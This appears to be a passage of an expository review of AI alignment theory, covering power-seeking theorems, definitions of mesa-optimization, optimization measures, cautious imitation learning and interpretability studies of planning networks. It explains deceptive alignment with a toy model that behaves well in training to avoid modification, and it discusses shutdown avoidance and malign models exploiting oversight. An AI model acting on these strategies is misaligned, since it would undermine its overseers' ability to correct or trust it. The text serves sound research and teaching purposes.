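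In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a robot gets ten tries at a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. It bets that the door will open either at most r times or more than r times, and it succeeds if the bet is right. "At most r" has a 35% chance if r is 6 and a 62% chance if r is 7. A perfect robot therefore switches bets at r = 7, from which we can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. More tries would narrow this range. An imperfect robot may choose the worse bet when the two have similar chances of winning. The range of r where this can happen grows like the square root of the number of tries, so as a fraction of the tries it shrinks like one over the square root.

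The guarantee is weak for rare events, which matter a lot for safety. If P is 0.01, a perfect agent with 51 sub-goals reveals P only to within 0.02, so a one-in-a-hundred accident might look impossible or three times as likely as it is. The theorem also needs long-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve in the next step reveals nothing about these probabilities. To open a door in one try, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

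The researchers tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, which suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in small environments.

This theorem requires the agent to have less causal knowledge than the earlier one does. If fire and smoke always appear in the same time step, a robot can plan for any goal without knowing which causes which, as long as the environment stays the same. It needs to know if the environment changes so that smoke can appear without fire, for example when someone brings in a smoke machine.

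Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model for planning, or what it knows in any deeper sense. Their algorithm recovers the true environment, not the agent's beliefs about it. If we instead assume that the agent has a model and acts competently according to it, the same algorithm returns that model, even if it is wrong. This version would suit the Hugging Face agents, which were mistaken about their scorer, but it assumes that the agent has a model instead of proving it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

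### Do capable agents seek power?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study what the best policies for different goals have in common. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the most total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, if each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

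Suppose a robot can either switch itself off permanently or go through a door and stay in one of three rooms. It maximizes its long-run average reward, and we draw the reward for each final state at random between 0 and 1. The robot's power is the average, over these draws, of the best reward it can still reach. Its power is 1/2 once it is off, because only one reward is available, and 3/4 once it goes through the door, because it can choose the best of three.

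The main theorem does not depend on how we draw the rewards. If a reward function makes being off the best outcome, swapping the rewards for "off" and the first room makes going through the door best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the door as favour the switch. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, 18 of the 24 ways to assign them to the four states favour the door.

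In its general form, the theorem applies to two sets of long-run outcomes when swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and neither set shares states with the remaining outcomes. Then, for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes average reward does at least as well by ending up in the larger set. "Most" means that among all the ways of reassigning any reward function's values to states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is often a single state with no way out, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

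This is not true by definition, because the action that leads to more power is sometimes a detour. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the path to less power is optimal with probability 2/3.

Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that trained AI systems, even superintelligent ones, will probably seek power, though people often cite the theorem as evidence that they will. The main difficulty is that training does not pick a policy by choosing at random among the 24 assignments. If a designer gives the robot its highest reward for switching off once its work is done, the 18 other assignments that make the door the better choice are irrelevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that do not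 encourage harmful power-seeking.

The count also depends on how we describe the states. Suppose the robot can switch off with its arm in any of four positions, and we count each position as a separate state. There are now seven final states, and being off is best for four-sevenths of the assignments. To argue that the robot will avoid shutdown, we would need a reason to treat the four positions as one outcome.

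Finally, trained policies are rarely optimal, and a system may pursue something other than its reward, as the maze agent does. In a footnote to a revised version of their paper, Turner and colleagues say they assume that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which is sometimes roughly true and sometimes not. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends some of the results to nearly optimal policies. Also in 2022, Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a system's goal can redirect it to other outcomes. They proved that retargetability is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies in many kinds of decision-making, including some that are far from optimal.

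That answers the objection about optimality, but "tendency" still refers to a count of possible goals. To turn the count into a probability for a trained system, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each goal.

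## Why is there no agreed definition of mesa-optimization?

The kind of algorithm that training produces partly determines how likely a model is to end up with a particular goal. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues defined the kind that worried them. They called a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score highly on an objective function it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that fits this description. They conceded that there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and the field still has none. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the term informally.

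### The vocabulary of 2019

Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer. They distinguish a model's mesa-objective, the objective its own search uses, from its behavioural objective, the one an ideal observer would infer from its actions. A system that is not an optimizer, such as a brick, has a behavioural objective but no mesa-objective.

A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its objective still agrees with the base objective in new situations, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on the training data. Suppose a cleaning robot's mesa-objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. If the easiest dust to collect in training is on the floor, the robot cleans well there, but in a home with potted plants it may vacuum up the soil.

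Deceptive alignment is a kind of pseudo-alignment in which the model performs well in training to avoid being changed. Suppose a model will run five times on a grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training can change its parameters only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training will replace its objective, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it can go to B in the other three. This strategy makes sense only if the model's objective covers what happens after its parameters change, and the model accurately represents what training rewards and predicts that the threat of modification will end.

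### Why the definition looks inside the model

Evan Hubinger defended the definition on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Two models can behave identically in training even though one searches for ways to achieve an objective and the other follows a collection of heuristics. They may behave very differently outside training. Which one we get depends on the training algorithm's inductive biases, such as a preference for simple algorithms. Hubinger argues that we need to know what an optimizer looks like inside to say whether a bias favours optimizers.

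Filan objected that training selects mostly for behaviour, and that we understand behaviour much better than the internals of neural networks. Hubinger agreed with both points but replied that behaviour in training cannot distinguish the two models. His reply seems right, but it makes the definition hard to apply. When Filan asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea but guessed that most were not.

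### Which systems count?

We can test the definition on four systems.

| System | Does it search? | Does it contain an objective? | Is it an optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with a move for every chess position | no | no | no |
| Network that plays a game by learned heuristics | probably not | unclear | probably not |
| Thermostat | no | arguably, the set temperature | probably not |
| Chess program that compares lines of play | yes | yes, its scoring function | yes |

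The table and the chess program are clear cases, even if they play the same moves. Hubinger's example of learned heuristics is OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. The agents seem to be trying to win, but Hubinger guesses that they have no very coherent internal objective. Hubinger called the thermostat an edge case even for having a behavioural objective.

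"Search" is hard to define because it comes in degrees. A chess program might look ten moves ahead, or two, or just score each legal move with a learned function and play the best. If that last method counts as search, an image classifier that scores a thousand labels and outputs the highest-scoring one might count too. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers, but their definition allows a search over "possible outputs". A program can also optimize without trying any alternatives. For example, it can minimize x² − 6x + 10 by solving 2x − 6 = 0, which gives x = 3.

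Filan tested the phrase "explicitly represented" with a badly written maze program. It stores the length of a path in a variable called "my_utility" and passes this to a function called "my_maximizer" that actually finds the minimum, so the program takes the shortest path. Hubinger answered that its mesa-objective is the negative of "my_utility", so the labels in a system's code do not determine its objective. But if we identify the objective by what the program achieves, we are defining it by behaviour again. Hubinger hopes that a good description of the mechanism will avoid both problems, but gives no rule for which descriptions are good. Looking at the code therefore does not automatically remove the sign problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found in behaviour.

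Evolution is another awkward case because the definition, read literally, excludes it. In the best-known example, Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimizer and human brains as its mesa-optimizers. But *Draft: Introduction to optimization* points out that evolution has no target written down anywhere.

Whether a search happens "inside" a system depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Programmers can combine a hand-written tree search with a network that learns to score positions. The whole program is an optimizer, but the network alone may not be. A language model might write down several plans, read them back and choose one, which spreads the search over many runs of the network and a text file. Hubinger and colleagues apply the term "mesa-optimizer" to the whole trained network rather than to part of it, but this doesn't settle whether to include the file.

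### Measuring optimization in bits

Another approach is to define optimization by its results. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes ranking the possible outcomes by preference and finding the fraction that are at least as good as what happened. The optimization power is

−log₂(outcomes at least as good / all possible outcomes)

An outcome in the top 1/1,024 therefore counts as 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a smaller example, in which achieving the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits.

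Filan objects that a bottle cap scores very well even though it doesn't choose anything. Suppose a litre of water could be anywhere in a room of 50 cubic metres. The bottle occupies one part in 50,000 of the room, so keeping one molecule inside scores about 15.6 bits. If we count each molecule's position separately, keeping all of them inside scores about 5 × 10²⁶ bits, far more than any chess program.

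One remedy is to compare the outcome with what would have happened by default. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines such measures using a probability distribution for what happens if an agent does nothing or takes some default action. The cap on an upright bottle now scores few bits, because the bottle would probably have kept its water anyway, but it scores many if the default is that somebody knocks the bottle over. The score therefore depends on the chosen default as well as on the preferences.

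Counting bits also leaves out how a system gets its results. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests that checkers requires no optimization power, because a program can now play it perfectly, as deterministically as water runs downhill. Yudkowsky's measure does assign optimization power to perfect play, and the same amount whether the moves come from search or from a lookup table.

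Hubinger and colleagues use bits in a toy model of when mesa-optimizers appear. Training has P bits of optimization to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs a different policy. Enabling the model to do x bits of its own optimization on each task costs f(x) of those bits. The total applied to each task is then

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose f(x) is 20x. Each bit of the model's own optimization then adds 1 − 20/N bits per task, so it helps only if N, the number of kinds of task, is greater than 20. This gives a reason to expect mesa-optimizers in varied environments, though Hubinger and colleagues say this analysis relies on many questionable simplifications.

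### Convergence, selection and control

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a broad range of starting points and despite disturbances. The definition excludes the bottle cap, because the cap does not return spilled water to the bottle. It includes a thermostat, heater and room taken together, because the room returns to the set temperature after someone opens a window.

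Flint's definition also counts a ball in a bowl as optimizing, because the ball rolls back to the bottom after a push. Mathematicians call the bottom of the bowl an attractor, and very simple systems have attractors. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, accepts that these systems optimize and says that agents are the more interesting class. This is consistent, but agents still have to be defined. Flint's definition also applies to the system as a whole, without picking out an optimizer within it. Dovetail suggests that it may be possible to attribute the optimization to a particular region if the system's states have a notion of locality.

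The alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two processes that people call optimization. Selection generates many candidates, evaluates them and discards the bad ones, as a chess program does with moves. Control acts in a single world and cannot undo its actions, as with a thermostat or a guided missile. Applied to trained models, this distinction gives mesa-search, which is learned internal search, and mesa-control, which is any learned strategy that effectively steers towards an objective, whether or not it searches.

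This distinction matters for safety because a definition that requires search may miss some of the systems that motivated it. If the maze agent heads for red things by reflex, it is a mesa-controller but not a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition, yet it still ends up at the wrong object. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

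### Demski's programme for formal inner alignment

Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective, while outer alignment means making the base objective match what people want. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Demski argues that the central difficulty is that no theorem connects the base objective to the mesa-objective. Without such a theorem, we cannot rule out malign mesa-optimizers, or even guarantee that rough changes to the training objective will have rough effects on the model's goals.

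Demski considers "internal search" too vague for a theorem and suggests replacing it with something researchers can define. A replacement is "tight" if ruling it out also rules out the danger, even if it covers harmless systems too. One candidate is error on new data, which is tight because a model that makes no errors never betrays anyone. A low average error rate is not enough, because a model that is wrong once in a million answers might time that error to do the most harm. Demski therefore also suggests weighting errors by importance. Other candidates are heavy computation after deployment and explicit representation of goals, but nobody has shown that either is tight.

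Demski doubts that we can exclude mesa-optimizers by preferring simple models, the obvious approach if goals and planning take extra code. A model that predicts people already has to represent goals and planning, and a short piece of extra code might turn any harmless model into a treacherous one.

Preferring fast models has problems too. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer. But a lookup table for 100-bit inputs needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so the smallest circuit will often use a cleverer algorithm, which might include search. Demski reports that Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy have proposed counterexamples. Limiting computation per step may not help either, because a model that runs for years could spread a dangerous calculation over many steps.

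Researchers even disagree about which failures count as inner alignment failures. In the comments on the prospectus, John Wentworth argues that an objective has no definite meaning without its training data. If the two together specify what we want, the best possible solution is aligned, and the only remaining inner problem is that an imperfect search may find a different solution. On this view, the maze agent's mistake is an outer alignment failure because the training mazes never distinguished doors from red things, whereas Hubinger and colleagues consider it a typical inner alignment failure. Demski replies that a problem can be both, and that real training has to fill in missing information, which may introduce unwanted optimizers. A theorem could therefore be about inner alignment under one researcher's definition but not another's.

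### A guarantee for imitation

Some theorems don't define mesa-optimization but still limit what a malign model can do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator and can ask the demonstrator to choose an action instead of choosing one itself.

The program keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities as it observes the demonstrator. At each step it considers only the top models. A model qualifies if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of all models at least as likely as it, including itself. The program's chance of taking an action is the lowest probability that any top model gives that action. The rest of the time, it asks the demonstrator for help. Suppose there are two top models, and one gives two actions probabilities of 70% and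 30%, while the other gives them 60% and 40%. The program takes the first action 60% of the time and the second 30%, and asks for help the other 10%.

A malign model can therefore veto an action but cannot push its probability above what the true model allows, as long as the true model stays among the top ones. If w is the true model's prior probability, it always stays there with probability at least 1 − α/w. Requests for help also become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, and there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

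|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Cohen and colleagues then prove that, if the true model stays in the top set, events very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the program.

They illustrate the method with a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There are 531,441 possible models of the employee. Over 32,768 steps, the program asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs. The theorems guarantee far less. With the α used there (10⁻¹⁴) and equal prior probabilities, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be informative for a run of that length. The theorem about unlikely events is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than 10¹⁶ zeros after the decimal point. That includes things the demonstrator would never do, but the good results in the example come from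 the simulation, not the theorems.

The theorems also assume that the true demonstrator is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many contexts. Demski estimates that a list containing an exact copy of a person's brain would need at least 10¹⁰⁰ entries. An inexact model might be enough, but then a malign model could sometimes predict better and force the inexact one out of the top set.

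Demski's most serious objection is that malign models can control when the program asks the demonstrator for help. A self-driving car, for example, might ask in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. The theorem about unlikely events rules this out by assuming "fairness", meaning that an action has the same effects whether the program or the demonstrator chose it. That assumption fails in cases like the car's, because asking for help causes a delay, which is itself an effect.

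*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses the same cautious imitator to restrain a reinforcement learning agent. Developers often penalize an agent for its KL divergence from a trusted policy. If that policy is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, the agent can exploit strange actions that still have some probability under the imitator because of its uncertainty. The cautious imitator gives zero probability to any action that one of its top models rules out, which prevents this exploitation if the true model is among those top models.

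### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Take Goodhart Seriously* describes inner misalignment as the difference between the best possible solution to the training problem and the one that training actually finds. This definition is precise and doesn't require a mesa-optimizer, but it counts every misclassified photograph as inner misalignment. It can also fail to count the maze agent, because if the training problem contains only mazes with red doors, seeking red things is a perfect solution and the difference is zero.

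Kapelko proposes detecting mesa-optimizers with a definition of agency as a balance of curiosity and empowerment. But the 2019 definition describes a different concept. A chess program searches for moves that score well, but it has no curiosity or tendency to sustain itself.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define danger instead of mesa-optimization. They consider a system trained only to estimate the probability that statements are true, with a guardrail that withholds answers the system predicts would increase the risk of a specified harm. The predictor is dangerous if deploying it with this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of that harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a chosen threshold. This definition covers increases caused by an inner optimizer or by anything else, so it is tight in Demski's sense for that harm.

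They sort predictors into bands by how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. Then, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a trillion and C is a million, the probability is at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety argument depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. This rules out the kind of reinforcement learning that trains systems to bring about outcomes. They argue that R should be small because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors,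 and a random predictor would be very unlikely to make these.

Demski's point about short pieces of code is a reason to doubt the argument about R. Coordinated errors are rare if each error occurs independently, but a single rule, such as "underestimate the risk whenever it helps this plan", could produce all of them. If a random network is more likely to implement simple rules than complicated ones, dangerous predictors could be much more common than we would estimate by counting error patterns. The bound would still hold, but it might be too weak to be reassuring.

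## Do optimizers found inside trained networks settle the definition?

Several teams have reported finding optimizers inside trained networks, but they have not all counted the same thing as optimization. The 2019 definition requires internal search and an explicitly represented objective, and the worry was that this objective might differ from the one used in training. Finding search, an explicit objective or such a difference does not imply the other two.

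### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Language models can learn a new task from examples in their prompt, without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the network does this by running gradient descent on the examples. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, repeatedly moves a model's parameters a small step in the direction that reduces its error fastest.

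Language models are transformers, which represent their input as a list of vectors called tokens. Attention layers let each token collect information from the others. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that a single simplified ("linear") attention layer can compute exactly one step of gradient descent for a linear model.

Suppose the prompt contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for y when x is 3. The model is y = wx, w starts at 0, the error is half the sum of the squared differences, and the step size is 0.1. We can get the prediction in two ways:

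- Gradient descent: the gradient at w = 0 is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. One step moves w to 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3.
- Attention: the layer multiplies the query's x by each example's x, which gives 3 and 6. It uses these as weights to add up the examples' y values, 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplies the total by 0.1, which gives 3.

The correct answer is 6, so one step gets halfway there. (The paper averages the error over the examples, so its step size would have to be 0.2 to give the same result.) The layer also subtracts the new predictions from the examples' target values, leaving (1, 1) and (2, 2). If a second layer does the same calculation on these, it adds 1.5 to the prediction, giving 4.5, the same as two steps of gradient descent.

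The researchers then trained such layers on random linear problems. Apart from a difference in scale, the trained weights matched the construction. The trained layer also performed about as well as gradient descent on inputs larger than those in training, where both did badly. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent and behaved like an improved version of it. The paper concludes that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to networks trained to predict the next token.

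A single layer doesn't fit the 2019 definition well, because it never compares different values of w and never computes the squared error, which appears only in our derivation. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the calculation is also a form of kernel smoothing, a statistical method that predicts with a weighted sum of known answers. They consider that description too limited for deep networks, which take repeated steps towards a lower error. This seems right. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm an optimizer, so it would be odd not to call many steps of gradient descent one just because they happen inside a network.

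Even so, the objective of this inner process is to fit the examples in the prompt, which is close to what training rewarded. The process adjusts a prediction and doesn't choose actions to bring about an outcome, so it is weak evidence for the kind of mesa-optimizer that worried people in 2019.

### When does training find this solution?

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proves that the best single linear attention layer for random linear regression problems performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which can use different step sizes in different directions. A later theorem shows that idealized training with infinitely small steps reaches this solution.

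*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies next-token prediction. Each vector in a sequence is the previous one multiplied by a diagonal matrix W, which differs between sequences. The network is again a single linear attention layer, and its initial weights have a special diagonal form. If the coordinates of the first vector are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite moments, training converges to a layer that estimates W with one step of gradient descent and uses the estimate to predict the next vector.

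This optimizer can perform poorly. If the first vector is normally distributed, the predictions average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence. The layer must use the same step size for every sequence. Sequences with large values need small steps and dominate the training error, so the step is too small for most of the others. The method works if the first vector always has a single non-zero coordinate of fixed size. If the first vector is always all ones, training generally does not lead to ordinary gradient descent, though simulations suggest it leads to something like the preconditioned version.

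Two papers from May 2026 go further. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) covers a classification problem and includes softmax, a step in ordinary attention that the linear version leaves out. The trained layer performs one step of normalized gradient descent. But the researchers trained it to imitate gradient descent, so the theorem does not show that an optimizer would appear without such training. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) extends this kind of result to reinforcement learning.

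These theorems are precise because each covers a particular algorithm and family of problems. The 2023 paper on preconditioned gradient descent acknowledges that it is hard to define mathematically what learning gradient descent would mean for general functions. A theorem about mesa-optimization in general would need at least such a definition.

### Do language models work this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that the results extend to real language models. The networks in the earlier experiments were trained only on the kind of problem used to test them, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples at once gives the same result whatever their order, but language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. When the researchers compared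 in-context learning with gradient descent on the language model LLaMA-7B, the two changed its output in different ways.

Shen and colleagues also point out that the construction, scaled up to LLaMA's size, would set more than 99.99% of the entries in two kinds of weight matrix to zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This argument is weaker than the one about order, because the construction only fixes certain products of matrices, and two matrices with few zeros can have a product with many. The argument about order doesn't by itself exclude an algorithm that processes the examples one at a time. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. *Learning without training* (2025) still treats it as a central question whether in-context learning is real learning or a way of steering the model towards something it can already do.

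### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Networks that play games are closer to the original worry because they choose actions. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine the same type of network, which runs its three layers three times before each move. Researchers trained it by rewarding it for solving levels, but didn't give it a model of the game or a planning algorithm.

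*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for plans. These are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted whether the player would step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps.

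To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations to represent "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on which layer they changed, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels. A similar change made it push a box along the long route in 56% to 81% of levels. Random changes of about the same size had the same effect in 28% to 34% of levels for the player and 4% to 32% for the box.

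In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted the network's box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push, and that its plan changes 60% faster while circling. It seems to have learned to circle to give itself more time to plan.

The two teams disagree about what to call this. Bush and colleagues count the network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They conclude that it does, and that its method resembles a search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. As evidence that it evaluates plans, they give examples in which the network starts with an obvious route that won't work and then replaces it. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve "search" for generating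 several plans, evaluating them and picking the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later examined the network in more detail and found that 59 of its 96 channels hold the planned routes. Each channel stores one number per square. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The network's weights extend each route one square at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the route's last few steps, which lets another route grow. Where routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

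There is a good case for calling this search, since the network builds alternative routes and keeps the strongest. It is less clear whether the network has an explicit objective. It represents where the targets are, but a route's strength doesn't necessarily measure how good the route is.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied the network alone. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker network does not.

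For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then copied activations from the changed position into the network's calculation for the original one, one square at a time. One of the most important squares was the one the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activations there in one of the middle layers could reduce the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. A probe could also predict this later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

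Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network does consider several lines, and looks up to seven moves ahead in some positions.

The network doesn't always play the move it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collects 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers favor the winning move but the final output is a different one. Look-ahead still works in these positions. The winning move is usually a sacrifice, and the last layers usually replace it with a quieter move. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

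The network also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of these puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network played. So the network contains something very like an explicit objective, but its moves do not always follow that objective. An auditor who found the estimate and assumed that it controlled the network's play would mispredict the moves in those puzzles.

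### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

The clearest evidence of divergence comes from an experiment that did not test whether the agent used search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

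"The end of the level" could mean the far right or the wall there, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time. But its critic, which predicts reward, gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall. Whether a coin was present made no noticeable difference to these predictions. The actor and the critic had therefore learned two different wrong targets from the same reward.

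They also ran an experiment much like our maze example. An agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere. More varied training worked in these cases because the researchers knew which two goals to separate.

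Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new situation but the agent hypotheses predict its actions better than the device hypotheses. They could calculate this comparison only in a small grid world, and they say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Like the maze agent, the CoinRun agent might be acting by reflex, without searching.

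### Which parts of the definition have support?

| System | Search | Explicit objective | Divergence from the training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | no | no, the error is never computed | not shown |
| Many attention layers | arguably, as repeated steps | only implicit | not shown |
| Sokoban network | partly, as competing routes | targets represented, no value for plans found | not tested |
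| Chess network | look-ahead, with some evidence of several lines | yes, but it doesn't always control the move | a bias towards safe play |
| CoinRun agent | not shown | the critic's predictions, which the actor doesn't follow | yes |

None of these systems clearly meets the whole definition and also pursues an objective different from its training objective. The disagreement over the Sokoban network suggests that better tools for looking inside networks won't settle the definition alone. Both teams could read and change the network's plan, but they disagreed about whether it was searching because only one team's definition of search required comparing values.

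The experiments suggest how to look for the missing case, which would combine divergence with something close to search. Researchers could train a Sokoban network on levels where the targets are always on the right, then move the targets and read the network's plan. If the planned routes still grew towards the right, the network would be planning towards the wrong place. We would still have to decide whether it represents its objective explicitly.

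## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis claim, and what did its first theorems show?

Researchers could read the Sokoban network's plan because they guessed which concepts to look for, such as the direction in which a box would leave a square. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect such guesses to work in more complicated systems too. *Natural Abstractions* splits it into two claims:

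- Universality: many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions.
- Redundant information: these abstractions are functions of information that is redundant or conserved.

Either claim could be true without the other. Minds might share concepts only because they learned from the same teachers, and redundancy might identify quantities that no mind tracks.

Universality also requires that most minds draw on the same small pool of information, that this pool divide into fairly distinct concepts, and that a general mind be able to learn any of them. Someone who has never seen snow, for instance, lacks the concept but can learn it from a few examples. If AI systems and people are both general minds, people should be able to learn most of an AI's concepts, except those too detailed for a human brain. Natural concepts can include human inventions, so "car" may be as natural as "tree".

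### What stays predictable in a gas

A box of gas illustrates the second claim. The alignment researcher Nate Soares imagines trying to predict the velocity of one particle after a long time. Someone who knew the exact starting state and had enough computing power could simulate every collision. But even a small error in the starting state grows quickly. If each collision multiplies the error by ten, knowing the starting state to thirty more decimal places extends the prediction by only about thirty collisions, and a molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second.

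But collisions do not change the total energy. The energy and the number of particles determine the temperature, which gives the probability of each velocity. A superintelligence that cannot simulate the whole gas can do no better than these probabilities, so it needs energy or some equivalent concept.

Soares and Wentworth both hope that concepts like "tree" and "window" resemble energy in this respect. However, no physical law conserves windows, so a useful theory has to relax the requirement of exact conservation.

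### The Telephone theorem

Wentworth's early Telephone Theorem is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. It uses Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that separate one part of a system from the rest, so that once we know the blanket, the inside gives no further information about the outside. For a hot toaster, each surrounding layer of air is roughly a Markov blanket. A sequence of nested blankets forms a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, in which each layer depends on earlier ones only through the layer just before it.

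Let fₙ(Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ), which is what the nth layer implies about the original state. Chan, Lang and Jenner formalized the theorem in two parts:

- fₙ(Mₙ) contains all the information that Mₙ has about M₀.
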